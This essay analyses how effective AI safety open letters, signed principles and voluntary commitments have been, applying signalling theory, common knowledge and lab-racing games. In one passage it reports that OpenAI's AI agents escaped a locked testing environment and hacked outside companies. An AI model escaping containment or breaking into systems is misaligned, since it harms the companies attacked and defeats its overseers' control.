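# How effective open letters and signed principles have been as AI safety advocacy

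## What has been signed since 2015, and what counts as an effect

AI safety advocacy is the attempt to get governments, companies and the public to take seriously and address the harm that advanced AI could do, up to and including human extinction. Since 2015 advocates have relied heavily on publishing short texts with lists of signatories, including famous people if possible. Scientists, former presidents, actors, clergy and the staff of AI companies have all signed. Companies have also signed documents, mostly promises to governments. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, organised seven of the sixteen main documents.

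It is hard to judge whether open letters work because the term covers texts that ask for very different things, and people count very different results as success.

### Who signs, who is addressed, what is promised

An open letter is a public text with named signatories that asks an addressee to do something. The best-known case is the pause letter of March 2023. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024), FLI's own look back one year later, describes how it asked AI labs to halt "giant AI experiments" for at least six months. This meant systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The request was specific enough that anyone could check later whether the labs had complied.

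A statement of concern is a short signed text that asserts a risk or a priority without a detailed demand. The standard example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published two months after the pause letter. The one-sentence statement places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, without asking anyone in particular to take a specific action. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, while Meta's leaders did not.

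Signed principles are lists of general norms that signatories endorse. Examples include the 23 Asilomar AI Principles (2017) and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration's 33 principles range from labels on AI-generated content to criminal penalties for executives. Unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations drafted them at a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans (Hardin 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Because such principles address almost everyone, it is hard to say who has broken them.

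A pledge is a signatory's promise about its own future conduct. In 2018, companies and researchers pledged to take no part in developing, manufacturing, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision. A voluntary commitment is a pledge that a company makes to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Most signers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The latest voluntary commitment, the White House Accord of September 2026, has no formal enforcement mechanism, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* points out.

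The titles don't help much in sorting the texts. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence demands a prohibition, according to the wording CyberScoop quotes, so it belongs with the open letters. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also has "statement" on its masthead, but its signers, employees of frontier developers, make a request of the US government. The 2024 Right to Warn letter is an open letter in which employees ask companies to make pledges. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes current and former staff who felt that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. AI for Less Suffering, a site that catalogues claims about AI, lists their four requests: no non-disparagement agreements on risk, an anonymous channel for reporting, a culture open to criticism, and no retaliation against people who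 go public after other routes fail.

Who signs depends a good deal on the request. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares four of the signatory lists and finds that the heads of AI labs backed the Asilomar principles and the CAIS statement, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign the pause letter. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, observes that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signers wanted binding rules. cash's *Nobelpreisträger fordern "rote Linien" für Künstliche Intelligenz* counts ten Nobel laureates among the signers and says the call was addressed to heads of state and government.

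### The documents and their numbers

Signature counts need care because they keep changing. Pacing the Frontier had 1,134 signatures on launch day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), 1,171 a day later according to its site, and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A launch-day copy of the list (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes 267 anonymous signers. It leans heavily towards Anthropic, with 533 signers, compared with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

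News outlets gave different signatory counts for the scientists' containment letter of October 2026, even on the first day. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* gives "more than 200", CNA gives around 400, and dpa-AFX (2026), in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe*, gives 463. The Superintelligence Statement grew from just over 1,000 names, in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, to about 134,000 in the Future of Life Institute's online list of letters. Mearian (2023), in *ChatGPT creators and others plead to reduce risk of global extinction*, says only that "hundreds" signed the CAIS statement.

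| Date | Document | Organiser | Addressee | Demand or promise | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | Research-priorities letter | FLI | AI researchers | Work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as capable | Over 8,000 |
| Jul 2015 | First autonomous-weapons letter | FLI | Governments, none by name | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Over 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, plus many thousands of others |
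| Jan 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | FLI | Everyone who builds or governs AI | 23 norms on research, ethics and long-term risk | Over 5,000 |
| Aug 2017 | Second autonomous-weapons letter | Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | States in the UN weapons convention | Protection from the dangers of such weapons | 116 company founders |
| Jul 2018 | Lethal autonomous weapons pledge | FLI | The signers themselves; governments | No part in making, trading or using such weapons | About 160 organisations and 2,400 people at launch |
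| Mar 2023 | Pause letter | FLI | AI labs | Six months or more without training systems beyond GPT-4 | Aguirre: over 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | CAIS | Nobody by name | Extinction risk as a global priority | Mearian: hundreds at launch |
| Jul 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government | US government | Testing before release, security, marking of AI content | 7 companies, then 8 more in September |
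| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments | The same governments | Published frameworks for handling severe risks | 16 companies at first |
| Jun 2024 | Right to Warn letter | Current and former lab employees | Advanced AI companies | Four protections for staff who raise risks | 13 |
| Sep 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | Heads of state and government | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Jackson: over 200 people and 70 organisations |
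| Oct 2025 | Superintelligence Statement | FLI | Nobody by name | No superintelligence before scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | The Decoder: over 1,000 at launch; Future of Life Institute: about 134,000 later |
| Mar 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | FLI and a coalition | Companies and lawmakers | 33 norms | Hardin: over 100 people at launch; its own list now has over 200 organisations |
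| Jul 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier developers | US government | Support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | Stan: 1,134 at launch; Willison: 1,324 five days later |
| Sep 2026 | White House Accord | US government | US government | Voluntary safety measures | CNA: 6 companies |
| Oct 2026 | Containment letter | AI and security researchers | AI developers and testers; governments | Cyber-capable models cut off from outside networks by default; an international body to set standards and log failures | dpa-AFX: 463 |

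The last column is a poor guide to importance. Thirteen lab employees who sign against their employers' wishes are doing something different from a hundred thousand people who fill in a web form. People with other aims also write letters. Four days before Pacing the Frontier came out, Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison counts 235 companies on it. OpenAI later joined them, and Stan reports that it had also officially endorsed Pacing the Frontier.

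### Five things "it worked" could mean

One way a letter can work is by getting reporters, the public or officials to spend more time on its subject. Political scientists call this agenda-setting and distinguish it from changing what people decide.

They might instead be asking about opinion, meaning what people believe and want. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans polled on the Pro-Human principles agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and the declaration's own site reports that 69% of 1,004 likely voters supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. These results suggest that the coalition chose popular principles. But pollsters had the answers by the month the declaration came out, so they can't show that its signatures changed anybody's mind.

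A concern has legitimacy when serious people can voice it without damaging their reputations. Legitimacy can rise while private opinion stays the same, because a researcher who has worried for years may speak up only once respected colleagues have. This kind of change depends on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed Pacing the Frontier because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

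The next kind of effect is government action (laws, executive orders, treaties, public money). The last is company conduct, meaning what developers actually train, test, release or hold back.

One of these effects does not necessarily lead to the next. Readers can follow a story about a letter and remain unpersuaded, or remember only a famous signatory such as Prince Harry. Voters can agree with a statement in a poll and then vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. Officials can accept that a worry is respectable and still think they have dealt with it. Four days before the containment letter appeared, for example, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to address rogue AI systems. A government can also act without changing the conduct the signers had in mind, since a company that must share its safety tests may still train as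 fast as it likes. The effects can also happen out of order. A company could rewrite its confidentiality agreements because its own staff signed something, with no new law and little press coverage.

The pause letter shows that a letter can attract wide attention without changing what companies do. Aguirre credits it with sparking a global debate and lists a year of regulatory activity, but concedes that the companies "have not paused" and if anything sped up. The Decoder also grants that the letter made headlines but finds no impact on the industry's pace. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* says the letter "pretty much did nothing", citing OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025 as proof. These accounts disagree less than they seem to. The letter failed to achieve its own demand, which concerned company conduct, but it may still have succeeded at something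 its signers did not ask for.

### What would have happened anyway

To credit a letter with any of this, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the letter, which nobody can observe. The comparison is harder for letters than for many other things because organisers publish them when people are already alarmed, and whatever alarmed people is likely to influence newspapers, ministers and companies even without a letter.

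Pacing the Frontier is a clear example of how hard it can be to tell whether a letter caused a company to slow down. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter, which a thousand of the industry's employees signed, came out on 28 July. According to Fortune (2026), its signers wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. A slowdown at a company that summer is therefore weak evidence that the letter had an effect, even if drafting began before the breach, because the breach would still have made its audience more receptive.

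The older cases have the same problem. FLI published the pause letter within weeks of GPT-4's release and a few months after ChatGPT's, when AI was in the news anyway. Aguirre applauds the EU's AI Act, among other developments, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, two years before the letter. When the CAIS statement appeared, G7 leaders had already called for technical standards on AI that month, and Altman had testified in the US Senate, as Mearian notes. In October 2026 the containment letter's signers asked for an international body that would log security failures. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* mentions that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested something similar, so both he and the signers will have a claim to credit if such a body is ever created.

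It can also be a mistake to conclude that a letter did nothing because companies kept accelerating after it. Without the letter, they might have accelerated more. It may also have worked slowly, or only together with the letters before and after it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, have signed so many letters that it may be nearly impossible to separate the effect of one from the effect of the series. Evidence that doesn't rest on timing alone can reduce the uncertainty, such as an official's written reason for a decision or an experiment that randomly assigns who reads the warning.

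### Four suspected costs

Dilution is the weakening of a text's content to widen its support, which may leave organisers with an impressive list of names under a sentence that commits nobody to anything. A signature may be cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice and does not bind the sender. A costly signal would be stronger evidence of sincerity, because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. Celebrity signers may draw attention away from the risk if the public argues about Elon Musk's motives or Prince Harry's expertise instead. Companies may use their signatures for safety-washing, which means showing concern for safety to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing their conduct to match.

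## Theory: what a signature tells those who read it

Someone who sees an expert's name under a warning has to infer from the signature what the expert thinks, and how much she can infer depends on who else would have signed. Economists have studied such inferences since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants in mind.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. The lecture *Signaling* explains that his model assumes education does not raise productivity. Able workers can still use education to set themselves apart if it takes them less effort than it takes others. Employers pay graduates more, but less able workers decide a degree isn't worth the effort, so having one indicates ability even though education made nobody more productive. LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009) states that the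 cost of the signal must be negatively correlated with productivity. If the cost and the reward are the same for everyone, the signal cannot distinguish able workers from the rest.

That condition has to be adapted for letters, because an employer's anger harms worried and unworried engineers about equally. They differ in what they gain by signing. Suppose a worried engineer values getting the warning out at 10, and an unworried one values the publicity at 2. If the harm from signing is 1 on the same scale, both sign and readers learn nothing. If it is 5, only the worried engineer signs. If it is 12, neither signs and there is no letter.

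Most signatories give up almost nothing by signing, which makes their signatures "cheap talk", but cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who responds to the sender's message with an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which part of a range the truth lies in, and the receiver can learn more when the two parties' preferences are closer. A sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can reveal nothing useful (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024).

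Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and an official wants her response to match it. A scientist knows the true figure but wants a response 10 points stronger. If the official took his figures at face value, he would add 10 to all of them, so she can't trust them. But he can credibly tell her whether the danger is above or below 30. She then picks the middle of the range he reports, which is 15 if he says "below" and 65 if he says "above". A scientist who knows that the danger is exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to lie. Neither does a scientist who knows any other figure. No finer report is credible. If he wanted only 5 extra points, he could credibly use three categories, and if he wanted 25 or more, she should ignore him.

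The *Statement on AI Risk* is much like the report of "above 30". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes several of its signers on the probability of catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80% in 2023, up from around 20% two years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave 70%, and another signer gave 50%. They all signed the same sentence, so a reader can tell from their signatures that each puts the danger above some level, but not how far above.

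Signatures are rarely pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and a signed warning falls somewhere between them. Nobody can check what a signatory believes, but colleagues will probably challenge a professor who signs a statement they know he doubts.

### What one name is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signature should change a reader's mind. Suppose she starts out 30% confident that a certain expert is seriously worried about AI. She thinks a worried expert would sign a letter like this one with probability 0.6 and an unworried one with probability 0.2. Then, once she sees his name:

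P(worried | signed) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

If signing takes more effort or carries more risk, the probability of signing might fall to 0.3 for a worried expert and 0.02 for an unworried one. Among a hundred experts, thirty of them worried, an average of 9 worried experts and 1.4 unworried ones would then sign. The probability that a signer is worried would be 9 / 10.4, or about 87%.

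| | Free to sign | Costly to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts who sign, out of 30 | 18 | 9 |
| Unworried experts who sign, out of 70 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Names on the letter | 32 | about 10 |
| Chance that a signer is worried | 56% | 87% |
| Chance that a non-signer is worried | 18% | 23% |

The strength of a signature as evidence of worry depends on how much more likely worried experts are to sign than unworried ones. Worried experts are 3 times as likely to sign the letter that has no downside for signers, and 15 times as likely to sign the one that does. The downside deters half of the worried experts who would otherwise have signed, but nine in ten of the unworried ones. So the second letter has a third as many names, but each is better evidence that the signer is worried. Not signing is more revealing for the first letter, though, because an expert who won't sign even when there is no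 downside is probably not very worried.

The 0.2 is the least certain number here, because the reader has to guess how often unworried people sign. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the CAIS statement "self-serving hype". If they are right that executives benefit from making their products sound dangerously powerful, an unworried executive might be just as likely to sign as a worried one. The ratio would then be 1 to 1, and the reader should stay at 30%. Someone who thinks executives gain nothing from frightening their customers will use a smaller number and end up well above 30%. Both are reasoning correctly from different assumptions. Much of the argument over whether signers are sincere is about how often unworried people sign, and interviews with signers are a better guide to that than theory.

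### Why a long list adds less than it seems to

One signature may be only decent evidence of a danger, but three hundred would be overwhelming if the signers had all made up their minds separately. Suppose a reader is 30% confident that the danger is real, and each expert is three times as likely to sign if it is. If the experts decide independently, one signature raises her confidence to 56%, two raise it to 79%, and ten raise it past 99.99%.

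But suppose the first expert studied the evidence and the other nine signed because they trust him. They would have signed after him whether or not the danger was real, so she learns nothing more about it from their names and should still be at 56%. Most real lists are somewhere in between. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the CAIS statement went first to a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and then to the major labs, where some employees signed. The order of signing can't show whether those employees were deferring to Hinton or had been worried for years and were waiting for somebody famous to go first, because the list would have grown the same way in either case.

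A signature list also leaves out the people who said no. If worried experts sign at a rate of 0.6 and unworried ones at 0.2, as with the free letter, organisers should expect 300 signatures whether they approach 500 experts who are all worried or 1,500 who are all unworried, and the published list would look the same in both cases.

Readers can notice some absences. CIO Dive pointed out that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face was on the CAIS list. Roose noted that Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of publication. LeCun's absence probably reflects his views, since he is well known for dismissing extinction risk. Amazon's absence could mean that its staff disagreed, its lawyers objected, or no one sent them the text.

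A long list of signatures is much better evidence of how many people hold a view than of what share of the field does. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the first day, which is a lot more than a handful even if a fair share of them were insincere.

### Common knowledge and hidden opinions

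A letter can also matter because of what its readers learn about one another. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) gives the example of two colleagues on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. Both hear her, but if neither can see the other, each may stay on the bus, unsure whether the other heard. They need to make eye contact, because if only one sees the other look up, the one who looked up may not realise he was seen.

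Chwe calls this a coordination problem, meaning that each person wants to act if enough others do, and he argues that solving one takes common knowledge. He uses email as an example. Cc and bcc deliver the same message, but only cc shows each recipient who else received it. An open letter works like cc because everyone who reads it can see who signed. If an organiser instead phoned three hundred researchers and heard the same worry from all of them, the researchers still wouldn't know that the others shared it.

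Some experimental evidence supports the idea that publicity matters separately from content. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes a study in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, in which Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera meant to change attitudes to violence against women. Attitudes did not change significantly among people who listened at home on a CD player, but they changed among people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. The study covered only one small community. People who hear something together may also talk about it afterwards, so common knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

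Publicity matters most when people have been hiding what they think. Social pressure can lead people to express preferences in public that differ from the ones they hold in private, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Kuran (1989) argued that a regime most people privately hate can look unshakeable because no one wants to be the first to object, and that a minor shock may then bring it down. *Now out of Never*, his paper on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, adds that people who hid their hostility to the regimes misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. People can be very wrong about what others think. In a 1972 survey cited by Chwe, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did.

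Kuran's mechanism depends on thresholds. In the University of Rochester's *COU 4* version, each person joins a protest only if a large enough share of the group takes part. In a group of 100, someone with a threshold of three-quarters joins when she expects about 74 others to turn out.

Suppose that, instead of protesters, there are ten researchers deciding whether to sign a letter. One will sign with no other names on it, one needs to see one other name, one needs two, and so on up to nine. The first signs, which is enough for the second, which is enough for the third, and so on until all ten have signed. But if the researcher who needed one other name needs two instead, the first signs and nobody else does. The number of signatures falls from ten to one, even though the researchers' private views are almost exactly the same. A low number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that people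 disagree with a letter.

An organiser can get around this by collecting names privately and promising to publish them only if at least three people sign. Three researchers agree to sign on those terms, and once their names are published, the other seven follow one by one. Chwe describes a similar system for reporting sexual assault, Callisto, which automatically forwards a survivor's evidence to the authorities if someone else reports the same perpetrator, so nobody has to be the sole accuser.

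The Center for AI Safety explained its statement in nearly these terms. It wrote that people can find it hard to voice concerns about advanced AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted a succinct statement to overcome this and open up discussion. It also wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concerns only in private. On this account, it doesn't matter much that signing required no sacrifice, because if many people already agree and each is afraid of being alone, they only need to see each other's names.

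The coming-out story seems more plausible for researchers and lab staff than for the most famous signatories. Sam Altman had just told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong", so his view was already public. The story fits Hinton better. He said he had quit Google that month so that he could speak more freely, which suggests that even he had something to lose by speaking. Hendrycks, who organised the statement, had an obvious interest in there being many people who had kept quiet about the same concern.

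Preference falsification can also add signatures. Once every respected colleague has signed, refusing becomes awkward, and people with private doubts may sign to avoid a fuss. The rate at which unworried experts sign would then rise gradually from 0.2 towards 0.6. If so, a letter that makes a worry respectable also makes the signatures on the next letter less informative.

### Two laboratories

It is harder for a statement to change what companies do. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each slow down or race. The table below lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

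| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A prefers to slow if it expects B to slow (4 against 3) and to race if it expects B to race (2 against 0). Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the labs can get stuck racing even though each would prefer that both slow. Let p be A's confidence that B will slow. Slowing is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should slow if p is above two-thirds. A joint statement can lead both labs to slow if it raises each lab's confidence above that threshold.

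The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a well-known objection to this. A lab that plans to race gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races. So each lab wants the other to slow, whatever it plans to do itself, and would sign the joint statement either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". The theorists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would work anyway.

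Experiments partly support both sides. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that players who could not communicate tended towards the worse outcome and that talking moved them towards the better one. But agreements were fragile in games with the feature Aumann pointed to, where each player strictly prefers one choice by the opponent. Charness found that talk did help in such a game. He also examined whether it matters if players choose their move before or after they send their message. Aumann's argument is most convincing when the move comes first, because the message can then only be an attempt to influence the other player. By the same logic, a lab that signs after committing to its next big training run gives its rivals very little evidence of what it will do.

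The problem becomes much worse if the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because whoever finishes first takes the whole market.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Common knowledge doesn't help, because even a lab that is certain its rival will slow has a reason to race. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares cheap talk with letting players see each other's previous moves, in both of these games and a third. Seeing past moves was more effective than talk in games whose structure gives players no reason to believe each other's words.

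Chwe proposes solving a dilemma like this by changing people's motives, through penalties or through repeated dealings in which a cheat loses later cooperation. A penalty of 2 for racing alone cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3 and turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the stag hunt. He also notes that setting up penalties is usually itself a coordination problem, since most people will help enforce a rule only if others do. So signatures might still be useful in a prisoner's dilemma, as support for a binding rule rather than as promises to slow down.

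Whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how likely they think catastrophe is, and how much of that risk they think slowing down would remove. Axios used "prisoner's dilemma" in a 2026 headline about the labs, and the commercial case for that is easy to make. The leader gets the customers and the investment, and may also believe that it would handle the technology more responsibly than whoever is in second place. The case for the stag hunt is that extinction would kill the winner too. An executive who shared Hendrycks's odds would put the payoff from racing alone well below 4, while one with LeCun's views would see no reason to.

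The companies' behavior so far doesn't show which game they are in, because both labs racing is a stable outcome in the stag hunt too. Roose described them as "furiously racing" while they warned of grave risks, and that combination doesn't prove hypocrisy, though people often take it as proof. The test would be what a lab does when it is confident that its rivals have stopped, and there has been no clear case of that.

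Even if most companies are in a stag hunt, one that isn't can be enough to prevent cooperation. If B's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. Cooperation is also harder with more companies. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all five slow is only 59%, which is below the two-thirds that A needs if a single racer is enough to ruin the benefit.

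### The arithmetic of dilution

Each claim that organisers add to a letter tends to reduce the number of people who can sign it in good conscience. Suppose a letter makes five claims, that AI could cause extinction, that it could do so soon, that companies won't prevent it on their own, that governments should step in, and that they should start with a pause. If 80% of experts accept each claim and their opinions on the five are independent, about 33% accept all five (0.8⁵). If the letter made only one of these claims, 80% could sign it, more than twice as many.

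Opinions on these questions are surely not independent. Someone who expects extinction soon is more likely to want a pause. If the same 20% reject every claim, the other 80% accept all five, and a longer text loses nobody. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence, but there is still a lot of pressure to make long lists of principles bland. If a list had 33 independent norms, as many as the Pro-Human AI Declaration has, about 98% of experts would have to accept each one for half to accept them all. This calculation overstates the problem, because in practice people sign lists that contain a few items they dislike.

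The CAIS statement was deliberately brief. Hendrycks told Roose that its 22 words were meant to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or about what to do. He said the statement avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message". He used "dilutes" to express the opposite worry, that extra demands would distract from the main point. Both worries are reasonable, but shortening a text to address his makes the other one worse.

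The short version makes it harder to know what else the signers would support. In the five-claim example, 80 out of 100 experts sign the one-claim letter, but only 33 of them accept all four other claims. A minister who takes the list as backing for the whole programme is wrong about 47 of the 80 signers, or 59%. Vaguer wording also makes each signature less informative. If 90% of worried experts and 80% of unworried ones would sign a mild sentence, a signature raises the probability that an expert is worried from 30% to less than 33%.

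A one-sentence warning is also of limited use to the two laboratories. To move from racing to slowing in the stag hunt, each has to know what the other has agreed to do. The CAIS statement could make it common knowledge that both lab heads regard reducing the risk of extinction as a global priority, but each would still have to guess whether the other would train a bigger model next month.

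## Comparing the texts: broad support and vague wording

If organisers weaken a text to win signatures, the wording should show it. A strong demand specifies who must do what, at what point the duty begins, by when or for how long, and how an outsider could check that it was done. Leaving out these details lets more people sign but makes broken promises harder to detect.

### Five texts, five questions

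The table applies those five questions to five prominent texts. "Yes" means two people who disagree about AI would probably still give the same answer after reading the text. "Partly" means the text touches on the point but leaves the decisive part open. For the two long lists of principles, the table shows how many items earn a yes. Another reader could reasonably classify a few items differently.

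| Text | Actor | Action | Threshold | Date or duration | Way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | 4 of 23 | 3 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Pause letter (2023) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| CAIS statement (2023) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | 8 of 33 | 14 of 33 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

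The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the most specific of the texts. It asks all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the labs don't act quickly. Its weakest point is the threshold, because AI has no agreed unit of power. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests the total computation used in training as a proxy but gives no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much GPT-4 took. Fortune (2023) pointed out that FLI wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but didn't explain how anyone would verify it. These gaps mattered little in the end, because the labs did not pause, and even a vague threshold is good enough when companies go far past it.

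For the CAIS statement, the answer to all five questions is no. *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'* reports that some critics of the pause letter had accepted the risk but rejected the remedy. Partly for that reason, the CAIS statement proposes no solution, so a minister could open a small research office and claim that extinction risk was now a priority. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does little to clarify what making it a priority would involve, because governments deal with those two threats in very different ways.

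The CAIS statement is blunter than the pause letter about what its signers believe. FLI's letter said AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity" but put its worst fears as questions, such as whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction could sign that letter because he worries about propaganda and lost jobs. He would find it much harder to sign the CAIS statement, which puts extinction from AI next to nuclear war. People who call the CAIS statement watered down are right that it dropped the demand for a pause, but wrong about how it describes the risk.

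The Superintelligence Statement falls between the two. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Presumably governments would have to impose the prohibition, but the statement doesn't mention them or define superintelligence. The preamble on the *Statement on Superintelligence* website describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and office work but was bad at long negotiations might count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble.

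The conditions for lifting the prohibition are just as vague. The statement doesn't specify how much public support would count as strong buy-in, or whose opinions count towards a scientific consensus. The press release cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but it's unclear whether there would be strong buy-in if the same share later wanted companies to build it.

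Signers and critics have read different policies into this one sentence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* announced it under a headline about a "Superintelligence Moratorium". The blogger Zvi, who also signed, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that its loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development in that time. One of those critics, the policy analyst Dean Ball, couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

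### Ninety per cent at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted the Asilomar Principles in a way that made bland wording likely. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected a long list of views on how to manage AI and condensed it by looking for overlap. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and proposed improvements, new principles and sometimes several competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the participants on every version. All 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

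In a room of 100 people, 11 could block a principle under that rule. Drafters will try to replace a phrase that 15 people dislike with one that only 5 dislike, and they can easily do that by choosing a word that everyone can interpret in their own way. The rejected versions would be the best evidence of how often this happened, but FLI's account doesn't include them. The field's immaturity may also have contributed to the vague wording. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, calling the conference a standard-setting exercise "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

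FLI also published short interviews with researchers who signed, which show how differently they understood the same words. Principle 10 asks for highly autonomous AI systems whose goals and behaviour align with "human values". Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, read this as being about giving machines the right objective, because robots will optimise whatever we tell them to. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted it to also cover systems that advise a human decision maker, and wanted the system's values to match that particular person's. These readings can conflict. If a loan officer is prejudiced, an AI system aligned with his values may be badly misaligned with everyone else's.

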